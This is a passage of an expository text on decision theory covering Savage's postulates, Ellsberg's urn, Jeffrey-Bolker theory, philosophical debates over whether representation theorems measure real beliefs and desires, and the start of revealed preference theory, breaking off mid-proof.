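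The method assumes that people choose whatever has the best expected consequences. Ramsey thought this was roughly true, and Bradley defends him on the ground that nobody can measure anything without some theory of it. The first step is more doubtful, because once Ana has a bet on the number plate, she does care whether it is even. Bradley therefore requires only that, leaving bets aside, the plate make no difference to the value of other propositions. Ramsey's proof that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability also uses an assumption that contradicts the rest of his framework. Bradley instead assumes that, however good or bad a thing is on average, some further circumstance would make it exactly as good as any other thing.

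### States, outcomes and acts

Savage divided a decision into states of the world and outcomes rather than using neutral propositions. States are what the agent is uncertain about and cannot control, and outcomes are what she cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state. In Savage's own example, which Buchak's handbook chapter retells, a cook must decide whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette. Breaking it is the act that yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and no omelette if it is rotten. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which the egg is rotten.

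Suppose a café gives out vouchers for a drink that depends on tomorrow's weather. Here are four of them:

| Voucher | Dry | Showers | Steady rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | tea | tea | water |
| G | coffee | water | water |
| F′ | tea | tea | coffee |
| G′ | coffee | water | coffee |

With three drinks and three kinds of weather, there are 27 possible vouchers. Savage assumes that Ana has preferences over all of them, whether or not the café would ever print them.

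### The seven postulates

- P1, ordering: Ana's preferences over acts are complete and transitive.
- P2, the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcome in some state, that outcome doesn't affect which of them she prefers. F and G both give water in steady rain, while F′ and G′ both give coffee. So if she prefers G to F, she must prefer G′ to F′. This does the work that independence did for lotteries, and it gives a meaning to her preference "given" that there is no steady rain.
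- P3, the same ranking in every state: if she prefers coffee to tea, then replacing tea with coffee in the showers column improves any voucher. The exception is an event that Savage calls null, where no change of outcome matters to her. He takes this to mean that she is certain the event won't happen.
- P4, comparative probability: if she would rather win coffee on dry weather than on showers, with water otherwise, she would also rather win tea on dry weather than on showers. Her bets then reveal a single ranking of events by likelihood, whatever the prize.
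- P5, some preference: she is not indifferent between all acts. If she were, her bets would reveal nothing.
- P6, fine division: suppose she prefers one act to another. For any outcome, however terrible, it is possible to divide the states into finitely many events so small that inserting the outcome into either act on any one of them would not change her preference. Twenty coin tosses have over a million possible sequences, and a broken leg on just one of them would probably not put her off a voucher she likes.
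- P7, dominance over outcomes: if she finds an act at least as good as every outcome another act could give, she finds it at least as good as the other act, and likewise with "at most as good".

P7 is needed only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. Extending the theorem to these acts also requires utility to be bounded, so that no series of prizes can grow in value without limit. Otherwise, one could construct a version of Bernoulli's St. Petersburg gamble in which the prizes double in utility instead of dollars, and its expected utility would be infinite.

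Savage needed P5 and P6 so that preferences would contain enough information to measure probability and utility. They are not plausible as demands of rationality, because it is not irrational to be indifferent to everything or to live in a world with only a few states.

### From bets to numbers

Savage defined one event as at least as likely as another if the agent is at least as willing to stake a prize on it. The first five postulates ensure that this ranking has the properties of a ranking by probability. For example, if Ana thinks dry weather is more likely than showers, she must think "dry or steady rain" is more likely than "showers or steady rain". This follows from the sure-thing principle, because adding steady rain to both bets changes their outcomes in the same way. P6 then makes the ranking precise enough that only one probability function fits it. Savage could then use these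 probabilities to treat each act as a lottery and apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

If an act f yields outcome x₁ on event E₁, x₂ on E₂ and so on, its expected utility is EU(f) = P(E₁)u(x₁) + … + P(Eₙ)u(xₙ). The theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy the seven postulates, there are a probability function P and a bounded utility function u such that f ≽ g exactly when EU(f) ≥ EU(g). P is unique, and u is unique up to positive affine transformation. The converse can fail, since an agent in a world with three states could maximize expected utility and still violate P6, which requires infinitely many states. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* cites later theorems that work with finitely many states.

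We can find Ana's probability of rain tomorrow using ten coin tosses. There are 1,024 possible sequences, and she doesn't mind which of them wins her a coffee, so each has a probability of 1/1,024. We then offer her a choice between winning the coffee if it rains and winning it if the tosses match any sequence on a list. If she prefers the rain bet when the list has 307 sequences, but prefers the list when it has 308, her probability of rain is between 0.2998 and 0.3008. More tosses would narrow the range.

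If the probability of rain is 0.3, the probability of dry weather is 0.7. Since Ana's utility for tea is also 0.7, she should be indifferent between tea for certain and a voucher that gives her coffee if it is dry and water if it rains. If showers have a probability of 0.2 and steady rain 0.1, the expected utilities are 0.63 for F, 0.7 for G, 0.73 for F′ and 0.8 for G′. G exceeds F by 0.07, and G′ exceeds F′ by the same amount, as the sure-thing principle leads us to expect.

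Savage's definition of "more likely" is harder to accept than the arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the case of someone who is indifferent between all outcomes. She may be sure that it will rain, but her choices between bets could not reveal this, and on Savage's definition she would think rain no more likely than a drought. P5 excludes such people, which is reasonable for a method of measuring belief but less so for an account of what belief is.

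### Impossible acts

A constant act yields the same outcome in every state. Savage needs constant acts to place outcomes in the preference ordering, and P3 and P4 both depend on them. Some are easy to arrange, such as a voucher for tea in any weather. But if the outcome is "a miserable wet stroll", the constant act would give Ana a wet stroll even on a day without rain.

Describing outcomes less fully would avoid the contradiction but make P3 implausible. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so if the outcome is just "lemonade", its value depends on the state. To satisfy P3, the theorist has to rewrite the outcome as "lemonade in hot weather". Savage's set of all possible acts then includes one that provides lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. Robert Aumann made a similar complaint in a letter to Savage, published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage,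 8 January 1971* (1987). One of his examples was the act "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise."

Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, shows how common such acts are. Suppose someone can own a firm or not own it, and either choice leads to $100 or nothing. If a state specifies what each choice would lead to, there are four states and therefore 16 acts. But no act can yield $100 in the state where both choices lead to nothing, and none can yield nothing in the state where both lead to $100. Only four of the 16 acts are possible, and neither constant act is among them. If a theorist kept only these four, preferences among them would provide too little information to reveal the agent's beliefs.

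This matters less if preferences are judgements, since Ana can perhaps compare impossible acts much as she can compare two fictional lives. It matters more if preferences are dispositions to choose, because nobody can offer her a choice between impossible acts. Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues similarly argue in *States and Contingencies* that states that resolve all uncertainty give the theory much of its power, but specifying them can undermine the assumption that the preferences are observable.

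### Aumann's letter and Savage's reply

Aumann also asked Savage about a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, calls him Mr Smith and works out what his bets would reveal under different assumptions about how his wife's death would change the value of money to him.

Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving. If she dies he will carry on, but every dollar will be worth only half as much to him. A bet that pays $100 if she lives is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him. A bet that pays $100 if a coin lands heads is worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 50 = 37.5, since he has an even chance of winning it whether she lives or dies. He therefore prefers to bet on his wife, although he thinks the two events equally likely. His preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates, but Savage's method derives from them a probability of two-thirds that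 she survives. Savage's P is unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state, and other pairs of probability and utility also fit Mr Smith's bets.

If money would be worthless to him after her death, the method gives a probability of zero that she will die. Other reactions do violate a postulate. Suppose grief would make him cautious, so that x dollars would have a utility of √x if she dies and x if she lives. He compares a bet on her death, which has a 50% chance, with a bet on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives. With a prize of $100, the bets have expected utilities of 5 and 10, but with a prize of $9, they have expected utilities of 1.5 and 0.9. The size of the prize changes which event he appears to think more likely, contrary to P4.

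Savage replied that he had long been aware of these difficulties in a confused way. He considered them serious but was prepared to live with them until something better came along. To fit the case into his theory, he suggested imagining that Mrs Smith dies in the medical sense but is restored to her husband in good health. "$100 and a healthy wife" would then have a fixed value and could occur in any state, but this requires another impossible act. Baccelli concludes that nobody can identify Mr Smith's beliefs from his choices alone, and that the theorist also needs preferences about choices Mr Smith could never face.

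### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg challenged the sure-thing principle with a problem involving only small sums of money. Someone draws one ball from an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer A to B, because they know how many red balls there are, and prefer D to C, because they know that 60 balls are green or blue. No probabilities fit both preferences. Give $100 a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. If A is better than B, then:

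P(red) > P(green)

If D is better than C, then:

P(green) + P(blue) > P(red) + P(blue)

Subtracting P(blue) from both sides gives P(green) > P(red), which contradicts the first result. The preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, since the second pair of bets differs from the first only in paying $100 on blue. Changing the utility of money would not remove the contradiction, because every bet has the same two prizes. Savage had withdrawn his answers to Allais's problem, but Ellsberg reported that Savage, when tested on problems of this kind, wanted to keep the choices that violated his own principle.

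The main theories that accommodate these choices drop the assumption that the agent uses a single probability function. In maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, the agent has a set of probability functions and judges each act by its lowest expected utility across the set. If the urn might contain anything from 0 to 60 green balls, the worst case for B is that it contains none.

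Schmeidler's Choquet expected utility replaces probabilities with weights that need not add up. It has the same form as rank-dependent utility, except that the weight on each improvement is assigned to an event rather than to a known probability. Someone might give red a weight of 1/3 and green and blue weights of 1/6 each, but give "green or blue" 2/3 and "red or blue" 1/2.

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji's smooth model (2005) keeps ordinary probabilities over the possible contents of the urn. The agent calculates an act's expected utility for each possibility, applies a function that flattens out as it rises, such as a square root, and then averages the results. This lowers the value of acts whose expected utility varies with the contents of the urn. The last column below assumes that the 60 balls are equally likely to be all green or all blue.

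| Bet | Maxmin | Choquet | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| B | 0 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| D | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

All three put A above B and D above C, but when an agent gives up the sure-thing principle, learning that a state has not occurred can reverse her preference between two acts that were equally bad in that state. In an example of Schipper's, act a pays $132 in the first state and nothing in the second, while act b pays $36 and $60. Both lose $36 in the third. The agent considers two probability functions, one that gives each state 1/3 and one that gives them 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. By the maxmin rule she prefers a, because its lowest expected value is $24, compared with $20 for b. If she then learns that the third state has not occurred and updates both functions, the lowest values become $44 for a and $48 for b, so she switches to b.

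Schipper also doubts that Ellsberg's choices refute Savage. A subject who does not entirely trust the experimenter may suspect that the urn contains a 91st ball that pays out on A and D but not on B and C. If she also expects 30 balls of each colour, bets A to D are worth about $34, $33, $66 and $67, and her choices maximize expected utility. Such a specific suspicion is unlikely to explain why so many people choose as they do. But the example shows that the contradiction depends on the theorist's list of states, and we cannot tell from the choices alone whether the subject has the same list in mind.

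### Jeffrey and Bolker: ranking propositions

The sure-thing principle also requires that acts not affect how likely the states are. Suppose a smoker deciding whether to quit defines the states by how long she will live. She would enjoy either a long or a short life more with cigarettes, so by the principle she should smoke. This reasoning is mistaken because smoking makes a short life more likely. Savage would have her use different states, such as how her body is disposed to react to smoke. But to choose suitable states, the theorist must already know which ones the agent believes are independent of her acts, even though the theory is supposed to derive her beliefs from her preferences.

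In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a theory that avoids this problem. The agent ranks propositions, and acts are simply propositions that she can make true. If p can be true in the mutually exclusive ways p₁, …, pₙ, its desirability is:

Des(p) = P(p₁ given p)Des(p₁) + … + P(pₙ given p)Des(pₙ)

The smoker's chance of a short life is now conditional on her smoking, so she can describe the problem as she sees it. She also does not have to rank impossible acts, because the ordering leaves out any proposition she is certain is false.

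The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for this theory. Besides completeness, transitivity and continuity, he assumed that propositions can always be divided into finer ones, and added two axioms. Averaging requires that if p and q cannot both be true, "p or q" ranks between them, or level with both if they are equally good. The other axiom is impartiality, which Jeffrey admitted "is there because we need it". Suppose p and q are equally good, and a third proposition r excludes both and is better or worse than they are. If "p or r" is as good as "q or r", then p and q must be equally likely, so the two combinations must also be equally good with any other such proposition in r's place.

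Jeffrey's theory has a problem with acts that are evidence of good outcomes but do not cause them. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if he expected her to take only that one, and nothing if he expected her to take both. Jeffrey's formula favours taking only the closed box, since doing so would be excellent evidence that it contains $1 million. Many philosophers object that the money is already there or not, so taking both boxes leaves her $1,000 better off either way. Savage's theory also favours taking both if the states are the possible contents of the closed box. Causal decision theorists, beginning with Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978, replaced Jeffrey's conditional probabilities with the probabilities of what would happen if the agent performed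 the act.

Bolker's theorem also gives a weaker uniqueness result than Savage's. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 40% chance of rain, and that rain has a desirability of 0.6 and dry weather −0.4, which average to zero. We can multiply the probability of every proposition by one plus its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same factor. As long as every desirability stays above −1 by some margin, the new numbers satisfy Jeffrey's formula and rank all propositions as before, but the probability of rain is now 0.4 × 1.6 = 64%. The farmer's preferences therefore do not determine whether he thinks rain is more likely than dry weather. If desirability had neither an upper nor a lower limit, any such change would make some probabilities negative, so the original probabilities would be unique.

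The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is one reason economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, since many of them distrust claims about beliefs that preferences cannot establish. It also describes two ways to restore uniqueness. Bradley has the agent rank conditional propositions too, such as "if it rains, the match is off". The philosopher James Joyce would add axioms about which propositions the agent finds more likely, although he thinks Jeffrey's theory is right not to derive exact beliefs from preferences. Joyce's remedy is natural for a realist but unavailable to anyone who thinks beliefs are only a way of describing preferences, and for them there may be no fact about which weather the farmer expects.

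## Whether a representation describes what the agent believes and wants

Savage's method gave Ana a probability of 0.3 for rain and a utility of 0.7 for tea. Someone could make three different claims with such numbers:

- A theorist can represent Ana as maximizing expected utility, because some probabilities and utilities reproduce her preferences.
- Ana does maximize expected utility. She believes and desires things to those degrees, and her preferences fit them.
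- Ana ought to maximize expected utility.

A representation theorem proves only that agents who satisfy its axioms can be represented as having certain beliefs and desires, not that they actually have them. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that a theorist can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't one.

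In another of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, Sherlock Holmes begins as an expected utility maximizer. A blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, yet he prefers a plan that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities, although they no longer describe what he believes and wants. Such a mind may be impossible, but they argue that ruling it out requires an assumption about how beliefs, desires and preferences are connected, which the theorem does not supply.

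### Constructivism and realism

Constructivists think that preferences are fundamental, and that Ana's probability of rain is 0.3 because of how she ranks bets. The philosopher Patrick Maher called attributions of probability and utility "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) describes this as the standard interpretation of theorems like Savage's and Jeffrey's. It also points out that, oddly, "maximize expected utility" is then no longer advice, because if Ana's preferences don't match the calculation, the theorist has used numbers that aren't hers.

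Realists think instead that Ana ranks bets as she does partly because she is 30% confident of rain. The philosopher Edward Elliott defends this view in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. Meacham and Weisberg, more cautiously, would take the notion of "degree of belief" from everyday talk about confidence and leave psychologists to find out what degrees of belief are, or whether the notion is workable.

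Constructivism is attractive because it replaces vague everyday notions with exact ones and explains what justifies putting a number on a belief. It also doesn't require preferences to be nothing but choices. A constructivist can regard Ana's preferences as judgements in her mind and deny only that separate quantities of belief and desire underlie them.

### Different beliefs, same preferences

Savage proved that only one probability function fits Ana's preferences, but he assumed that probabilities combine with utilities by the expected utility formula. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, changes the formula and the probabilities together. He replaces every probability p with b = 9p + 1:

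| | Dry | Showers | Steady rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| b | 7.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

The new numbers are not probabilities. An impossible event gets 1, a certain event gets 10, and "dry or showers" gets 9.1, which is one less than the sum of 7.3 and 2.8. The new rule multiplies each outcome's utility by b, subtracts that utility once, and adds up the results:

V(f) = [b(E₁)u(x₁) − u(x₁)] + … + [b(Eₙ)u(xₙ) − u(xₙ)]

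Since b − 1 = 9p, V is always nine times the expected utility, and the two rules rank all acts the same way. Voucher F, which gives tea unless there is steady rain, has an expected utility of 0.63 and a V of (7.3 × 0.7 − 0.7) + (2.8 × 0.7 − 0.7) = 5.67. Voucher G, which gives coffee only if it is dry, has an expected utility of 0.7 and a V of 7.3 − 1 = 6.3. Ana's preferences cannot support one description over the other, so Zynda concludes that being representable as having probabilities is not the same as having them.

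It is tempting to reply that b is just p in other units. That reply doesn't work for a change in which the utilities absorb the difference. Suppose Ana thinks her train is as likely to be late as on time, and a drink is worth the same to her either way. An offer of x if the train is late and y if it is on time has an expected utility of:

½u(x) + ½u(y) = ¼ × 2u(x) + ¾ × ⅔u(y)

The right-hand side describes someone who thinks the train has only a one in four chance of being late, but who values any drink three times as much if it is. Under both descriptions, "coffee if late, otherwise water" has a value of 0.5 and "tea if on time, otherwise water" has a value of 0.35. Every other offer also has the same value under both.

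One in four was an arbitrary choice. Elliott shows that a theorist can pick almost any other probability function c that doesn't rule out a state Ana considers possible, and multiply her utilities in each state by p/c. If c gives a late train one chance in a hundred, the multipliers are 50 and 50/99. Zynda's b keeps events in the same order of likelihood, but this c does not. Savage's method got Mr Smith's beliefs wrong because his utilities varied with the state. It gets Ana's beliefs right because her utilities don't vary, but her preferences would be exactly the same if it were wrong about her too.

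### An empirical claim or a definition?

A constructivist therefore needs a further assumption to get from preferences to beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption must be either an empirical claim or a definition, and that neither is adequate.

The boldest empirical claim is that people satisfy the axioms and that the resulting numbers describe their actual beliefs and desires. But belief is connected to emotion, perception and memory as well as to preference. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would still rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. Many will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. A theorist could say that the cheap groceries bring some special satisfaction, but if utility includes every impulse, habit and bias, it is just whatever part of preference belief doesn't explain, and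 saying that people maximize it tells us very little.

Perhaps the probabilities and utilities in a representation match the agent's beliefs and desires only roughly. Chambers and Echenique's theorem about agents who nearly satisfy the axioms offers some support for this, but it concerns their preferences and doesn't show that their beliefs are close to those of an expected utility maximizer. Meacham and Weisberg add that other theories, such as rank-dependent utility, approximate people's choices better than expected utility theory does, and that a rough match defeats the purpose of looking for an exact account of belief.

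A still weaker claim is that the numbers would describe someone's mind if her preferences satisfied the axioms. There is no evidence for or against this, because psychologists have not studied such a person. Meacham and Weisberg compare it to the claim that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires. They might lack these desires, or they might have the same ones as everyone else and enough willpower to always resist them.

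The alternative is to define "degree of belief" and "utility" as the numbers in the theorem. A definition can't be false, but most people violate the axioms, so they would have no degrees of belief. The few who did have them would maximize expected utility by definition, so telling them to do so would be pointless.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped the theorems would explain what belief and desire are. It matters much less to an economist who wants to predict what people will buy. She can accept the definition and its gaps, as long as she doesn't later treat the numbers as a measure of how much people want things.

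### From representation to obligation

Many decision theorists have used the theorems to argue that people ought to be expected utility maximizers with probabilistic beliefs. Their premises are that preferences ought to satisfy the axioms and that anyone whose preferences do so can be represented as such a maximizer.

An agent can satisfy the axioms without maximizing his own expected utility. In Meacham and Weisberg's example, Jones prefers to pour the aged whisky in front of him down the sink, even though drinking it has the highest expected utility given what he actually believes and wants. If his preferences as a whole match those of some possible expected utility maximizer, perhaps a puritanical one, he still satisfies all the axioms.

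The argument needs another premise, which the philosopher David Christensen called Representation Accuracy. It holds that if a unique probability function and utility function represent someone's preferences, they describe her real beliefs and desires. The premise faces the same dilemma as before, because it lacks evidence if it is an empirical claim and makes the supposed obligation impossible to violate if it is a definition. Defenders could conclude only that people ought to act as if they maximized expected utility, but that just repeats the premise that their preferences ought to satisfy the axioms.

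Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, noted that these arguments depend on a link between beliefs and preferences, and that preferences don't clearly belong to the theory of knowledge. He proposed treating this link as an obligation. If Ana is more confident of rain than of sunshine, she ought to prefer staking a prize on rain. Only one probability function ranks events the way her bets do, so it seems she ought to have the beliefs it describes.

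But functions that are not probabilities can order the events in the same way. Meacham and Weisberg give 1/(1 − p) − 2, which violates all the laws of probability. It turns Ana's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into about 1.33, −0.75 and −0.89, and someone with those degrees of confidence in the three kinds of weather would meet Christensen's requirement just as well.

Zynda allows that the argument could succeed if degrees of belief were purely qualitative. On that view, there is a fact about whether Ana thinks showers are more likely than steady rain, but no fact about how much more likely she thinks they are. Comparative principles proposed by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti then replace the laws of probability. One is that the more likely of two events, A and B, stays the more likely when we widen each to include a third event, C, that can't happen together with either.

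Meacham and Weisberg think this discards too much. Nobody needs to deliberate about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one would take a little longer, presumably because the two possibilities are closer in likelihood. They also find de Finetti's principles more plausible than the axioms about preference, which seems right. Someone who doubts that adding C to both sides preserves their order is unlikely to be persuaded by an argument that starts from Savage's postulates.

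### Lewis and Davidson

David Lewis and Donald Davidson offered an alternative to both sides of the dilemma, which was that the connection between belief, desire and choice is part of what these words mean. Lewis, a functionalist, held that beliefs and desires are whatever inner states play certain causal roles, such as responding to evidence and jointly producing action. He regarded decision theory as a systematic version of the core of our everyday understanding of people. On this view, a state that never led anyone to carry an umbrella or cancel a picnic would not be the belief that it will rain.

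Davidson, an interpretivist, held that what a person believes and wants is what a well-informed interpreter would attribute to her to make the best sense of what she says and does. The interpreter has to assume that the person is largely rational, since otherwise any belief could fit any behaviour. In 1980 Davidson used Jeffrey's theory to sketch how an interpreter might work out a speaker's beliefs, her desires and the meanings of her sentences together, starting from which sentences she would prefer to be true.

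These views make it harder, though not impossible, to imagine Holmes with Moriarty's mind but Holmes's preferences. Lewis allowed that a state might fail to play its usual role in one damaged individual if it plays that role in people generally. Neither view supports deriving beliefs from preferences alone. Lewis required the interpreter to credit people, as far as possible, with beliefs that their evidence supports. If Ana's train has been late on half the days this year, the interpreter should credit her with even odds rather than one in four. This is sensible, but it relies on what Ana has seen as well as what she prefers. Davidson thought that when all the evidence leaves two interpretations equally good, neither is more correct, and he compared choosing between them to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

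### When two representations mean the same

The comparison with temperature fits Zynda's example better than it fits the train example, and philosophers disagree about how far it holds. In 2008 Alan Hájek considered the reply that p and 9p + 1 are the same beliefs on two scales. He rejected it, arguing that a rational person's beliefs are supposed to obey the laws of probability and 9p + 1 doesn't, though he admitted that this argument was "perhaps flat-footed".

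Elliott answers that the requirement for beliefs to obey the laws of probability must mean that some probability function can accurately represent them, since beliefs are not numbers and so, strictly speaking, neither obey nor break those laws. The requirement is still met if 9p + 1 is also an accurate representation. Hájek's reply works only if there is at most one correct way to put numbers on someone's beliefs, a view Elliott calls numerical realism. Hardly anyone holds the equivalent view about utility.

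A less strict view, scalar realism, treats confidence like length, which can be measured in metres or inches. Multiplying every probability by ten leaves the ranking of acts by expected utility unchanged, so only the ratios matter. Elliott thinks this is still too strict, and illustrates this with length. Joining a two-metre rod to a three-metre rod makes a five-metre rod. If we instead label each rod with ten to the power of its length in metres, the labels are 100, 1,000 and 100,000, and we combine them by multiplying. Physicists would have to rewrite their equations for stretched springs, but the springs would behave as before. In his slides for *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott shows that a scale can even run backwards. If we label each rod with ten minus its length, the labels are 8, 7 and 5, and we combine them by adding and then subtracting ten.

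He therefore compares whole theories rather than isolated lists of numbers. Two representations describe the same beliefs and desires only if a fixed rule converts the belief numbers of one theory into those of the other, and a second rule does the same for the utilities. Each rule may depend only on the number itself, not on the event or outcome it belongs to. The rules must preserve the preferences of every agent the theories cover. Any combination of beliefs and desires must also be possible, because realists regard the two as independent causes of preference.

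Zynda's b passes this test, and so does ten to the power of p with a rule that multiplies instead of adding. The second description of Ana and the train fails because coffee's utility of 1 would have to become 2 if the train is late and ⅔ if it is on time, and a fixed conversion can't turn the same number into two different numbers.

A rank-dependent description is harder to interpret. Suppose Ana's confidence in each event is p², which makes her 0.49 confident of dry weather, but because of her attitude to risk she gives each chance a weight equal to its square root. The weight on dry weather is then 0.7 again, and her preferences are unchanged. On the usual reading, this describes an agent with a different psychology, who has low confidence and a taste for risk. One could also read p² and the square root together as a more detailed account of what p describes, but even then p² alone would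 not be her confidence in the original sense.

| Alternative description of Ana | Numerical realism | Scalar realism | Structural realism (Elliott) | Constructivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10p, same rule | different | same | same | same |
| 9p + 1, new rule | different | different | same | same |
| 10 to the power of p, new rule | different | different | same | same |
| p², with a taste for risk | different | different | different | same |
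| Other odds, with utilities that vary by state | different | different | different | same |

Elliott's account deals convincingly with Zynda's example. It also shows that a realist can treat p and 9p + 1 as equivalent without conceding that only the order of likelihood is real, since how belief trades off against utility may be real too. But the account explains what representations mean and doesn't provide a way to find out which one is true. On his view, even odds and one in four are different states of mind, but Ana's preferences fit both. Constructivists will also reject its assumption that beliefs and desires are independent causes of preference. *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* accepts that a unique p need not measure an agent's confidence, and tries to prove a theorem that, on a realist reading, would ensure that it does.

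### Starting from probability and utility

Easwaran avoids the problem by reversing the usual order. He takes an agent's probabilities and the values of outcomes as given, and works out which preferences among acts she ought to have. He uses a few principles:

- Dominance: prefer an act that gives a better outcome in every state.
- Rearrangement: be indifferent between acts that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities.
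- Trade-off: be indifferent between two acts if each is better than the other with the same probability and by the same amount.

He then argues that if Ana ought to prefer one act to a second, and ought to be indifferent between the second and a third, she ought to prefer the first to the third.

Suppose a fair coin determines the outcome, and the numbers below are utilities:

| Act | Heads | Tails |
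|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Neither A nor B dominates the other. But A is better than C by 2.5 on heads and worse by 2.5 on tails, so by trade-off A and C are equally good. C is better than B on both heads and tails, so Ana should prefer A to B. Expected utility gives the same ranking, since A's average is 3 and B's is 2.5.

An older defence of expected utility is that in the long run, over enough independent gambles, the total utility will almost certainly be close to the sum of the expected utilities. Easwaran finds this inadequate because a good series of choices can include bad ones, and no finite series removes all the risk. His own approach has other advantages over the theorems. He can prove that the required preferences are consistent, which Savage had to assume, and he doesn't need an upper limit on utility. Ana also doesn't need to have preferences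 about impossible acts, as long as there are preferences she ought to have if she considers them.

Trade-off plays much of the role that independence played for von Neumann and Morgenstern, and it is open to similar objections. It requires indifference between a guaranteed utility of 3 and an even chance of 5 or 1, but Buchak's cautious agent would prefer the guaranteed 3. Easwaran suggests that a modified version of his theory may accommodate her, and he doesn't claim to have refuted the orthodox view. His construction also requires differences in utility to be meaningful independently of preferences between gambles. A realist can accept that, but for a constructivist it assumes what the theorems were meant to supply.

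### Facts and conventions about utility

Some features of Ana's utility function are conventions on any view, such as the choice of 0 for water and 1 for coffee. Both sides accept other features as facts about her preferences, such as her ranking of the drinks and her break-even point for tea.

The statement that the step from water to tea is 70% of the step from water to coffee lies in between. It follows from her break-even point if we value lotteries by averaging utilities, but Elliott's treatment of length suggests another way to write the utilities. We can replace each utility u with ten to the power of u, so that water gets 1, tea about 5 and coffee 10. We then value a lottery by raising each outcome's number to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. Every lottery keeps its rank, but tea is now less than half of the way from water to coffee. The size of the step is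 therefore meaningful only given a rule for combining the numbers with probabilities.

It is harder to say whether the 70% measures how much Ana wants tea. One person might give that answer because she likes tea, and another because she dislikes risk. If all their other preferences also match, a constructivist will say their utilities are the same. A realist can say they differ, but can't establish this from their preferences.

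Constructivists and realists also differ over the assumption that a drink has the same utility whether or not the train is late. A constructivist treats it as a convention that keeps the numbers simple, while a realist treats it as a claim about Ana. That claim would be false of anyone who values a hot drink more on a cold platform.

This affects what we can learn about motives from utilities, since a motive is supposed to explain behaviour. If utilities only redescribe preferences, "Ana took the tea because it had the higher utility" adds nothing to "Ana took the tea because she preferred it". A constructivist can still explain her choice by the preference itself, provided a preference is a judgement and not just a pattern of choices. But to find out how much she wanted the tea, apart from the risks she would take to get it, we would need other evidence, such as how disappointed she is when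 it runs out.

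## Revealed preference: utility from purchases and other observed choices

Savage's theorem requires Ana's preferences over every possible voucher, even vouchers that no café would offer. An economist usually has much less data, such as a list of what she bought and at what prices. Samuelson's 1938 theory starts from such purchases and assumes one rule. If someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she never buys the second when she could afford the first. Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, says the original aim was to move the theory of consumer choice entirely away from mental states such as preference and utility.

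Samuelson designed his method to get rid of utility functions, but by 1950 he was writing that his rule had gone almost all the way towards giving utility theory new foundations. Hendrik Houthakker completed those foundations that year with a stronger rule, which guarantees that a consumer's demand can be explained by a utility function. In the 1960s Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases, and Hal Varian later turned this into a practical test. Economists now use Samuelson's method mainly to test whether a utility function can explain a consumer's choices and to construct one.

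"Revealed preference theory" can refer to this research programme, to the thesis that choices are evidence of preferences, or to the stronger thesis that preferences are just patterns of choice. Philosophers have mostly attacked the stronger thesis, but the programme's theorems do not depend on it.

### Choices from menus

Suppose we know, for every menu the canteen might offer, which dishes Ana would be happy to choose. There may be more than one. Amartya Sen named two conditions on such choices:

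- Alpha: if she would choose a dish from a menu, she would also choose it from any shorter menu that includes it.
- Beta: if she would choose either of two dishes from a menu, and would choose one of them from a longer menu, she would choose the other from the longer menu too.

Someone who chooses soup from a menu of curry and soup, but curry when salad is added, violates alpha. Beta rules out being happy with either soup or a sandwich when those are the only options, but only with soup when salad is added.

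Dean, in *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, proves that choices from a finite set of options maximize some utility function if and only if they satisfy both conditions. The proof first builds a ranking by counting A as at least as good as B if Ana would choose A from a menu of just those two. This is complete, since she always chooses something. To see that it is transitive, suppose curry is at least as good as soup and soup at least as good as salad, but she would choose only salad from curry and salad. Then there is nothing she could choose from all three:

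- If she chose curry, alpha would require her to choose it from curry and salad, which she doesn't.
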